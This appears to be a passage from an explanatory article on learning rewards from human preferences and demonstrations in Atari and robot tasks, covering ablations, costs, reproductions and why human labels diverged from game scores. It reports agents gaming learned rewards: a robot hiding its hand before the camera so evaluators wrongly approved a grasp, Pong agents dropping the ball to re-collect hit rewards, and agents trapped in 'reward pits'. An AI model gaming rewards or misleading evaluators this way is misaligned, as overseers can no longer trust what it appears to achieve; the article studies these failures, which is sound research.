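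The Enduro result is particularly useful evidence because the team had also trained an agent to pass cars in the same game. The screen, available actions and learning algorithm were the same, and only the labels differed. So the agent's behaviour must have come from the labels, not from a clue to the game's goal that the researchers had forgotten to remove.

All three behaviours are easy to judge by eye, but OpenAI's announcement describes another that evaluators misjudged. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators approved the behaviour because they could not tell how far away the hand was. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because the reward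 model had correctly learned what people approved of.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced components one at a time to find out which were responsible for the results. These tests, called ablations, used 700 synthetic labels per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game. The results are again averages of five runs for robot tasks and three for Atari games.

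**Random queries.** In one variant, the program chose pairs of clips at random, which worked better on some tasks than choosing them by disagreement. Rahtz also noted that training seemed more likely to succeed with random pairs in his early experiments. He wondered whether choosing by disagreement overemphasizes strange clips and leaves too few labels for common situations.

Another variant used one reward model instead of an ensemble of three. A single model provides no disagreement to measure, so this variant also had to choose its pairs at random. The fair comparison is therefore with the random-query variant, since a comparison with the full system would mix the effects of two changes. Christiano and colleagues plotted the results for this variant, and for one without L2 regularisation, but did not discuss either. Rahtz managed without an ensemble or L2 regularisation on his simpler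 set of tasks.

**Single frames.** The third variant used comparisons of single frames instead of clips. The researchers could run it only on the robots, because the Atari reward model needs several consecutive screens. It performed much worse, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips.

The amount of behaviour each label covers may explain this. A 1.5-second robot clip contains 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task, so 700 pairs of clips cover 21,000 to 84,000 steps, while 700 pairs of single frames cover 1,400. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison, though less helpful per frame. People compared short clips almost as quickly as single frames, so clips made better use of their time.

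In the fourth variant, the oracle reported the total true reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than these scores, even though a score contains more information than a preference.

The team's explanation was that rewards vary widely in size in these tasks, which makes the numbers hard to fit. Suppose one clip has a total reward of 100 and two others have totals of 1 and 2. Missing the large total by 10 percent adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting 2 for the clip worth 1 adds only 1. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on the large totals, and the network may never learn to tell the small ones apart. A network trained on comparisons only has to predict which clip has the higher total.

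In Atari, the team removed the difficulty by limiting each reward to between -1 and 1, so the network in effect had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and comparisons performed differently from game to game, but neither was consistently better.

This variant tested only part of the case for comparisons, because the oracle's scores are always exact and so had none of the inconsistency of people's scores. Scores from real people would presumably have done worse.

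A fifth variant collected all its labels at the start of training, and its failures led to further experiments in 2018.

### What a run cost

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that training one Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor. Training took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $700 a month. Providing 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, priced at the US minimum wage of the time.

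The labour estimate is somewhat low. It is based on 3.6 seconds per label, but contractors took between three and five seconds on average. At five seconds, 5,500 labels take 7.6 hours and cost $55. The estimate also excludes failed runs, the researchers' time, and the time contractors spent learning the games.

Even so, the saving is large. Paying a person the same wage to watch all 50 million steps at normal speed would have cost about $6,700.

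Christiano and colleagues wrote that the method reduces the human involvement required by a factor of roughly 1,000. That figure lies between two ways of counting, since people looked at about one step in 180 (0.55 percent) but made only one judgement for every 9,000 steps. The abstract in the conference proceedings likewise says that people gave feedback on about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions, while the other version says less than 1 percent, which fits the share of steps people looked at.

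The team concluded from these costs that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. By its figures, an agent cost about $61 to train, and $25 of that was for computing, which would remain even without any human labour. But in DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the number of comparisons would have to come down before the method could be applied to real-world problems. Both views can be right, because an Atari clip takes seconds to judge and needs no expertise, but labour will dominate the cost if each judgement takes an expert an hour.

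### Rahtz's reproduction

Working from the published description, Rahtz used synthetic labels to train one agent to move a dot to the centre of a square and another to play Pong. He used human labels to train a third to keep level with other cars in Enduro. He did not attempt the robot tasks or the other five Atari games.

Rahtz's Enduro agent took about two and a half hours. Rahtz spent the first hour collecting 500 preferences about random play, the next half hour training the reward model on them, and the last hour training the agent while labelling continued. Rahtz used a time-limited version of the game so that the weather would not change, which avoided the confusion over backgrounds that the original team had reported.

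His system was also much simpler than the original. He dropped the ensemble and L2 regularisation, asked for labels at a constant rate, and made no allowance for random answers. According to the notes with his code, the milestones could be reached without these features. This suggests the central idea works without them, at least on easy tasks, though they may matter more on the harder tasks he left out.

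The hard part was getting the system to train at all. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz writes that he expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. Most of the work was debugging rather than writing code. Getting the system to work on the supposedly simple dot task took four times as long as writing the first implementation. He spent about $850 on rented computers and also used 1,500 hours on his university's machines.

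Besides the normalisation faults, Rahtz found a mistake in his use of dropout. Dropout should switch off the same parts of the reward model for both clips in a pair so that the network treats them alike, but his code switched off different parts for each clip. When he corrected this, training stopped working completely, for reasons he doesn't explain, although the reward model predicted preferences as accurately as before.

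Near the end of the project, Rahtz repeated a run that had succeeded on the dot task. He started three copies with the same settings, and only one worked. Rahtz attributes this to the instability of reinforcement learning in general. His implementation differed from the original, so his success rate does not apply to the 2017 experiments. But it shows that a single run can be misleading, and each of the 2017 results with human labels comes from a single run.

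*DIY RLHF*, a later small reimplementation, had similar trouble with harder tasks. It taught an agent to balance a pole on a cart in under 30 minutes of labelling and training. The cart drifted left at first, but another round of feedback almost eliminated the drift. In Pong and Donkey Kong, the agents learned some good behaviour and then got stuck, which *DIY RLHF* suggests more training would probably fix. The Donkey Kong agent headed for the first ladder but stopped halfway.

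Rahtz also questioned how much the reward model learns beyond its examples. While training the Enduro agent, he found that he had labelled clips covering nearly the full range of possible car positions on the track, so a network could do well by memorising which positions people liked, without learning a general rule. He suggested testing this with a much simpler model that would rank the labelled clips and give each new clip the reward of the most similar one. If an agent could learn just as well from that model, an agent's success with the neural network would not show that the network had generalised.

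## What did human demonstrations add in Atari?

An agent that learns from preferences alone begins with random play. In some games random play never gets far, so the clips all look alike and comparing them teaches the agent little. Ibarz and colleagues saw this as one weakness of the 2017 method. The other was that preferences convey only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Choosing the better of two clips gives at most one bit, and the team assumed 750 labels an hour. An expert playing the game picks one of 18 actions 15 times a second, which could convey up to 225,000 bits an hour. Most of that is redundant because each action is usually easy to guess from the one before, but even 1 percent of the 225,000 bits would be three times the most that comparisons could provide.

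In 2018 the team therefore gave the agent recordings of expert play as well. The policy learned from these recordings, and in some runs the team also used them to create extra labels for the reward model.

### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

The learning algorithm came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), a DeepMind paper in which the agent had access to the true reward. Like the 2013 Atari agent, it has a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Training reduces several losses at once, and two of them matter most here. In simplified form, the Q-loss is

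$$J_Q = \big(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward for the action, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there. The loss is zero when the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow.

Training with the Q-loss on recordings alone produces inaccurate value estimates. An expert visits a narrow part of the game and takes one action in each situation, so the network has no evidence about the other 17 actions. Some of its guesses about them will be far too high. Because the Q-loss uses the highest estimate in the next situation to update the current one, it spreads these overestimates to earlier situations.

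Hester and colleagues prevented this with a large-margin loss on the expert's actions:

$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other. Ibarz and colleagues used a margin of 1. Suppose the network's estimates are 2 for the expert's action and 1.5 for the best alternative. Adding the margin raises the alternative to 2.5, so the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when every alternative's estimate is at least 1 below that of the expert's action. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will then do what the expert did.

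The algorithm learns from small batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past play. New play from the agent replaces the agent's oldest play, but the expert's recordings stay in the buffer permanently, and the algorithm draws them more often than it otherwise would. The margin loss therefore continues to train the agent to imitate the expert throughout training, which improves performance in some games and harms it in others.

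Hester and colleagues found that demonstrations improved scores over the first million steps in 41 of 42 games when the agent also had access to the true reward. The agent eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games. An agent that only imitated the demonstrations did worse than the expert in every game.

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the true reward with a reward model. Their replay buffer stores what the agent saw and did but not the reward, which the program recalculates with the current reward model whenever it draws a batch. Keeping the rewards for old experience up to date probably helped a value-based algorithm cope with a changing reward.

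### The 2018 protocol

An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game for Hester and colleagues, and Ibarz and colleagues reused the recordings. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the policy learns mainly from the margin loss.
2. The policy plays the game, and an annotator or the synthetic oracle labels 500 pairs of clips from its play.
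3. In some runs, the program adds 1,000 automatic labels. It matches each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better.
4. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches. The Q-loss now uses rewards from a trained model, so it carries real information.
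6. The main loop runs for 500 iterations of 100,000 agent steps each. The reward model stays the same during an iteration. Afterwards the annotator or oracle labels new pairs, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches.

The first labels in this protocol are for play by an agent that has already learned to imitate an expert, whereas in 2017 they were for random play. The full schedule has 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 during the main loop, and the team also tested schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The oracle labelled after every iteration, but human annotators worked in sessions about six hours apart, each covering about 12 iterations. At that rate, a full run with human labels takes more than ten days.

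Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble of reward models used in 2017 because choosing pairs by how much the models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random and slowed the updates to the reward model. They also kept every label until the end of the run instead of only the latest 3,000.

### Results on nine games

The team kept six of the games from 2017 and dropped Space Invaders because it had no demonstrations for it. It added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent without demonstrations struggles to find any points. It compared imitation alone, preferences alone, demonstrations with preferences, and demonstrations with both preferences and automatic labels. Each result averages three runs of 50 million agent steps with the oracle's labels, except for some single runs with human annotators.

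In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress, however many labels they had. Hester and colleagues had trained an agent on the true reward, also without demonstrations, and it scored 0.1 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the expert averaged 33,220. The failure therefore didn't come from using preferences. If an agent never earns points, it can't learn from the score, and the oracle can only report ties.

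Demonstrations also helped greatly in Hero and Q\*bert. In Hero, extra labels did not help without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest set of labels beat an agent with no demonstrations and all 6,800 labels. The benefit levelled off quickly as more demonstrations were added. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, made a significant difference, and half gave scores similar to the full set.

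Enduro was the clearest exception. The expert averaged only 641 points, and agents that learned from 6,800 preferences without demonstrations scored 1,600. Agents with demonstrations and automatic labels scored 1,200, because the margin loss kept pushing them to imitate an expert they had already surpassed.

Imitation alone works unusually well in Private Eye, and adding preferences made the agent much worse. This is probably because points are so rare that most pairs of clips end in a tie, which leaves the reward model with little to learn from. The policy then trains on a poor reward and loses the behavior it had copied from the demonstrations.

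Automatic labels reversed this result. They rank an expert's clip above an early agent's clip even if neither contains any points, so the reward model gets some guidance where the oracle would report a tie. They also raised scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They made no significant difference in most other games, but they lowered scores in Breakout, where the best strategy is to send the ball through a gap in the wall so it bounces around behind, which the expert never did. Automatic labels are correct only if every moment of the demonstrations is better than every moment of the agent's early play, and this isn't true when the demonstrations are mediocre.

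Ibarz and colleagues give two counts of the games in which combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation. Their detailed results give eight, every game except Private Eye. The abstract and discussion give seven, and the discussion ties that figure to about 1,000 comparisons, which corresponds to the smallest labeling schedule. The method therefore won in seven games with few labels and in eight with enough. In six games it won in every condition they tested.

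### Comparison with the true reward

The next table compares the results of the full method, which used 6,800 oracle labels plus automatic labels, with those of agents that had the same demonstrations and the true reward. The imitation figures come from Hester and colleagues.

| Game | Expert's average | Imitation only | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
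| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | -8 | -20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored higher in seven of the nine games, by a factor of 3 in Hero and almost 25 in Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair. The oracle's labels contain information about the true reward, but they cover at most 340,000 agent steps, less than 1 percent of a run, while the other agents received a reward at every step. Ibarz and colleagues argue that a fair test would hide the reward from those agents in 99 percent of steps and that they would then score very poorly, but the paper does not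 report such a test.

The caveat is a reasonable point about efficiency, but the agent trained on the learned reward still scores only a third as much in Hero as the one trained on the true reward. The comparison is less exact because the true-reward figures match those of Hester and colleagues, who averaged each agent's best stretch of 3 million steps, while the learned-reward figures describe the end of training. Much of the Seaquest gap comes from the agents' failure to surface for air. The preferences also failed to convey how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

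Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in two games, Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge, Q\*bert and Seaquest, their agents still played far worse than the expert they had imitated.

### How much human time it took

At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations took far less time. The five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 agent steps, or 20 minutes at 15 steps a second. The recordings for all nine games total about five and a half hours.

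Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The saving was larger in Q\*bert, where an agent that needed about three hours of human work beat one trained on nine hours' worth of labels and no demonstrations. Those three hours consist of 84 minutes of demonstrations, the longest for any game, and the hour and a half it would take to provide the smallest set of labels.

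These figures leave out the time the expert had spent learning to play the games well. They also depend on having an expert, which the 2017 method did not need.

### A different learning algorithm

The 2018 agents differ from the 2017 agents in their learning algorithm as well as their use of demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues trained the 2017 Atari agents with advantage actor-critic, a policy gradient method. To separate the effects of the two changes, Ibarz and colleagues list their scores without demonstrations next to the 2017 scores. All the agents in this comparison learned from synthetic labels.

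| Game | Q-learning, 6,800 labels | Q-learning, 3,400 labels | Actor-critic, 5,500 labels | Actor-critic, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither algorithm is better overall. Q-learning did much better in Enduro and Breakout, and actor-critic did much better in Beam Rider. Learned rewards can train two different kinds of agent, but the choice of algorithm can matter more than doubling the number of labels. In Beam Rider and Q\*bert, the Q-learning agents scored lower with more labels, though this may be chance, since each result comes from three runs.

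This also means that subtracting the 2017 scores from the 2018 ones doesn't measure the effect of demonstrations. In Beam Rider, for instance, the 2017 agents scored more than twice as high as the full 2018 method. The comparisons within the 2018 paper are sounder, because the agents with and without demonstrations use the same learning algorithm.

### Ideas that failed

Because the margin loss held agents back in Enduro, the team tried phasing it out during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert demonstrations late in training. No single setting suited both kinds of game, and it would be hard to tell which kind a task without a score resembled.

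The team also discovered by accident that small visual differences could make the agent fail. The program that blanked out the on-screen score covered a slightly different area in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play, and this mismatch cut scores to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. The team tried adding noise and stronger regularisation to make the agent less sensitive, but both made it significantly worse. An agent that copies from images may therefore need its own view to match the recording almost exactly, which is easy in an emulator but hard with a camera.

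Sharing part of the network between the policy and the reward model made training unstable. The aim was to avoid duplicated learning, since both have to learn to interpret the same screens. Asking for preferences between two clips of expert play, to train the reward model on more of the game, made no difference.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) criticised the margin loss because it favours the demonstrator's actions over all alternatives, which tends to tie the agent to the demonstrator's level. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, they proposed T-REX, which learns a reward model from mostly poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If the reward model captures what makes the higher-ranked demonstrations better, the agent may be able to outperform the best of them.

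For each Atari game, the team took 12 episodes from a partly trained agent at different stages of its learning and ranked them by score, which gave 66 pairs of episodes. For most games, they cut 6,000 pairs of shorter clips from these episodes and assumed that the clip from the higher-scoring episode was better. That clip always started at the same point in the game as the other clip or later, so that the reward would tend to rise with progress. They trained the reward model with essentially the same loss as in 2017, then trained a new agent on the finished reward model with no further labels.

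T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout it scored 221 after learning from demonstrations that scored at most 32. Its largest gain, from a best demonstration of 800 to a score of 32,346 in Q\*bert, is less convincing because its learned reward tracked the true score poorly there. The agent had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed.

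Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with the 2018 method. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games that both papers cover (Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest) and lower in the other four. It used 66 comparisons of whole episodes. Brown and colleagues say the 2018 method used 3,400 labels, but the scores they quote for it come from the full schedule of 6,800. T-REX's demonstrations were also worse, by a factor of 38 on average. However, Brown and colleagues report the best of three runs, while Ibarz and colleagues report averages.

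The savings disappear in games that are hard to explore. T-REX scored zero in Hero. It also scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from recordings of novice human players, the best of whom had scored 2,600. T-REX uses demonstrations only to learn the reward, so its agent still has to explore the game on its own, whereas the 2018 agents began by copying an expert. *SPLASH!* (2025) adds that people may struggle to rank two long episodes that complete different parts of a task. That difficulty can't explain these zeros, because the rankings came from the games' own scores, but it would add to the problem if people did the ranking.

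*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also raises a theoretical objection by constructing a set of ranked demonstrations for which every reward that best fits T-REX's loss leads to a suboptimal policy. The example proves that learning from ranked demonstrations does not guarantee an optimal policy in general, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

### Recent successors

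The closest recent successor to the 2018 method is LEOPARD, which Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) introduced in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. It extends the idea behind automatic labels to the whole of training. Ibarz and colleagues ranked demonstrations only above the agent's first clips, while LEOPARD ranks them above everything the agent does, early or late. It can also use rankings among the demonstrations, as T-REX does, and examples of what not to do. The probability it assigns to a ranked piece of behaviour $\tau$ is

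$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' < \tau} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

where $R$ is the total learned reward, the sum covers everything ranked below $\tau$, and $\beta$ expresses how reliable the feedback is. If only one piece of behaviour ranks below $\tau$ and $\beta$ is 1, this is the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for a pair of clips.

On four standard tasks, including the simulated Half-Cheetah and Ant robots, LEOPARD outperformed two alternatives when results were averaged over 16 runs. One alternative learned a reward from demonstrations first and then refined it with preferences. This is good evidence for using both kinds of feedback throughout training, but all the feedback was synthetic and none of the tasks was an Atari game. Neither alternative was the 2018 method, which also uses demonstrations throughout training. Demonstrations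 alone gave the best results on Lunar Lander and Ant, so combining the two kinds of feedback did not always help. LEOPARD's central assumption, that demonstrations should rank above the agent's own play, would also be false in a game like Enduro, where the agent comes to outperform the expert.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea on a much larger scale, training one reward model for many robots on more than a million recordings, including many failed attempts. Nobody had rated how far each failed attempt got, so *Robometer* paired failures with successful demonstrations of the same task and labelled the demonstrations as better. It also created bad examples by playing part of a successful video backwards. Robots that learned with this reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative for each application. The labels needed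 no extra human work, and they rest on a safer assumption than the automatic labels of 2018, since a successful attempt at a task is better than a failed one.

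## Why did people's labels teach a different reward from the game score?

Most of the 2018 results used labels from the synthetic oracle, but Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors label clips in runs with demonstrations and no automatic labels. Agents trained on people's labels outscored those trained on the oracle's only in Beam Rider. In most games the two groups did about equally well, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong the agents trained on people's labels did clearly worse.

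No matter who labels the clips, an agent can score badly because the reward model doesn't fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximise the reward it is given. When people label the clips, they can also make mistakes, and they may want something other than a high score. The cause matters because a better network can't help if the reward model has already learned correctly that the annotator wants something else.

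### Plotting the learned reward against the score

To tell these causes apart, the team stopped updating a trained agent and its reward model and recorded more play. They totaled the learned reward and the true reward over stretches of 25 agent steps, the length of one clip, and over stretches of 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute, then plotted one total against the other. If the learned reward differs from the true reward only by a scale factor and a constant, the points fall on a straight line.

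With the oracle's labels, the points in most games lay fairly close to a line, especially over 1,000 steps. The team concluded that the reward models could fit the labels, so the agent was the likely cause of low scores in those games. Where the oracle's labels produced a line and people's labels did not, people must have made mistakes or judged by a different goal. The comparison slightly favours the oracle, because its plots show the best of several runs, while each game had only one run with human labels.

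The plots were a better guide than the reward model's training loss. The model's fit was worst in Enduro of the nine games, with a loss that stayed at more than four times the minimum set by the number of ties, yet the learned reward followed the score closely. Enduro awards points continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle then prefers one. The reward model couldn't predict these choices, but it learned to penalize crashes, which was enough for the agent to play well.

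It also helped to compare the learned rewards with the score over both short clips and 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, the model trained on people's labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a clip, while the model trained on the oracle's labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models agreed well with the score, and Hero showed a similar pattern. Small inaccuracies probably cancel out over a long stretch of play, but a consistent preference for something the game doesn't reward would not, so disagreement over 1,000 steps is more serious than disagreement over a clip.

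### Rewarding the means instead of the end

In Pong and Breakout, annotators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because it could make an easy hit when play restarted.

A small bonus for hitting the ball can be harmless. Rahtz's Pong agent learned successfully from a reward model that seemed to include one. The bonus becomes a problem when it is large compared with the reward for points. The agent can then keep collecting reward by missing the ball, restarting and hitting it again, much as the CoastRunners boat did by circling in its lagoon.

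The annotators may have picked up this preference from their instructions. The Breakout instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave contractors in 2017 began with hitting the ball with the paddle and then mentioned breaking blocks. In 2018, contractors again had instructions to judge only what a clip showed, but the paper doesn't say whether they also received the 2017 guides to each game. If they did, part of the apparent difference between people and the score came from the researchers' instructions. That explanation works less well for Pong, where the 2017 guide mentioned only getting the ball past the paddles.

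In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character explores dangerous underground rooms, annotators tried to help by penalising deaths, which the game's score does not do. The agent became passive. The annotators presumably wanted it to explore more carefully, but points are so rare that it could satisfy the learned reward more easily by avoiding danger altogether.

Encouraging exploration directly also failed. In games that are hard to explore, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in particular directions. Their labels created what the researchers called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The researchers had thought people might have an advantage over the oracle in these games.

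A likely reason is that the reward model's input is only the last four screens. If it has learned to reward walking towards a ladder, it will reward the tenth approach as much as the first, so the agent can step back and approach again for more reward. The annotator wanted the agent to go on and climb the ladder, but couldn't convey that with a 1.7-second clip of the approach. Ibarz and colleagues note that James MacGlashan and co-authors argued in 2017 that people are bad at shaping rewards.

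### When people's shaping helped

OpenAI claimed in its 2017 announcement that people sometimes shape a reward better than whoever wrote the original. Three results support this. In the 2017 Ant experiment, contractors preferred an upright robot, and their feedback was more useful than the simulator's own bonus for staying upright. In Enduro the same year, people rewarded progress towards passing a car. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues thought that implicit shaping by the annotator probably explained the higher score in Beam Rider.

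Pong seems to differ from Ant and Enduro because its agent can keep earning the intermediate reward without getting closer to the goal. It can collect easy hits while losing points. In Enduro, a car that keeps gaining on the one ahead will eventually pass it. In the Ant task, contractors chose the faster robot when both were upright, so standing still could not earn more reward than walking. This explanation fits the cases, but there are very few of them.

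### Mistaken labels

The 2018 annotators had an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. To measure how much this hurt performance, the team gave the oracle various error rates and trained agents on its labels. Apart from these errors, the oracle's labels followed the game score, so any loss of performance had to come from the errors rather than from a different goal.

Labeling error rates of 5 to 10 percent had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result there, alongside the penalty for deaths, but they don't explain much of what happened in Pong or Breakout.

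Montezuma's Revenge is probably so sensitive to labeling errors because points are scarce. A full run has 6,800 labels, so an error rate of 5 percent means 340 wrong ones. If only one pair in 50 contained any points, a figure chosen purely for illustration, only 136 labels could teach the model what scores. The wrong labels could then outnumber the useful ones if annotators also make mistakes on pairs that should be ties.

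Christiano and colleagues suggested other reasons why people's labels did somewhat worse than the oracle's in 2017. Different contractors on the same run may have judged clips inconsistently. They also worked at uneven rates, which could leave too many labels on a narrow part of the game. In Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips were confusing.

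OpenAI's announcement describes a robot that only appeared to grasp an object. The evaluators had the right goal, but they were all liable to misjudge depth in the same way. Because this error was systematic rather than random, averaging over more evaluators would not have removed it. Adding white lines to the scene fixed the problem by changing what the evaluators could see.

### How much better is better?

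Even a perfectly accurate annotator's labels convey the size of rewards poorly. Ibarz and colleagues give the example of a clip worth 10 points, which gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. To learn that 100 is much more than 11, the reward model needs comparisons involving clips with rewards in between, and whether it gets them is a matter of chance. If the labels show that 40 beats 10, 70 beats 40 and 100 beats 70, each comparison pushes two predicted rewards apart, and the gap between 10 and 100 grows to the sum of the three smaller gaps.

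*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that labels that only rank outcomes can leave the best behaviour undetermined. In its example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice, but if the win is worth 9, it averages -0.5 and the safe action is better. An annotator who always picks the higher outcome ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third in both cases, so the agent can't learn which action to take from these labels, however many it gets.

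Inconsistent answers can help a reward model learn how much better one clip is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the better clip more consistently as the gap in reward widens, so how often they choose it indicates the size of the gap. The Atari oracle always chooses the clip with the higher score, even when the scores are 10 and 11, so its choices don't provide this information.

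### Is summed reward the right model of human choice?

The Pong annotators may have wanted points all along and preferred clips with hits because a hit usually leads to a point. That would change the explanation given so far, which is that they wanted hits more than points. The error would instead be in the formula, which treats every preference as based on rewards earned inside the clip.

Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. They compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet lost any reward. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. Summed reward favours the first clip, although most people would presumably choose the second.

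They propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When chance plays no part in what an action leads to, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the situations at the start and end of the clip, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V^*$ is the highest return the agent could still earn from a situation. The probability of a choice comes from the same formula as before, with the sum of rewards replaced by the negative of the regret.

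Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a summed reward of -2, so the original formula predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because the robot will now need nine steps in total instead of five. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

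To test the two models, the team taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards given as amounts of money. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for each move. The team kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the game. Random guessing gives an average prediction loss of 0.69 on these labels, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. The two models therefore assigned typical probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.57 to the answers people actually gave, so the regret model predicted people better, but not by much.

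The models differed more when the team used them to learn rewards from a small number of labels. The regret model then led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model, though with enough labels both always did. However, the team had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that data this model did worse than a van moving at random.

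These people were not told to ignore what might happen after a clip, whereas the Atari contractors were told to judge only what they saw. The result makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the contractors considered what would happen next.

### Replies and later tests

The regret model has its own weakness, because it assumes that the annotator knows the best behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left will bring it out on the right. This person prefers to see the robot go left. An agent that knows how the grid works, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

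Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its summed reward plus the annotator's estimate of later reward, which may be wrong. The system learns the reward and the estimate separately, so it can discard a mistaken estimate and keep the reward. They support this with a theorem and simulations. They also cite the 2017 robot results as a sign that people anticipate later rewards. This evidence is weak because the learned rewards that seemed better shaped in those results came from the oracle's labels, and the oracle compared clips only by summed reward.

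In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine how much harm comes from mistaking a promising position for a rewarding one. Their task has a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the waiting state for a long time. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts about 100 steps. An agent that keeps going for the goal earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the stepping stone a value of 1, staying there seems to earn 1 per step, about five times what repeatedly going for the goal seems to earn. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

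According to the paper, this danger arises when the agent can rarely reach the real reward but can easily stay somewhere that merely leads to it. Reward pits fit that description well. But the proof covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of the error is probably too strict to hold exactly in real tasks.

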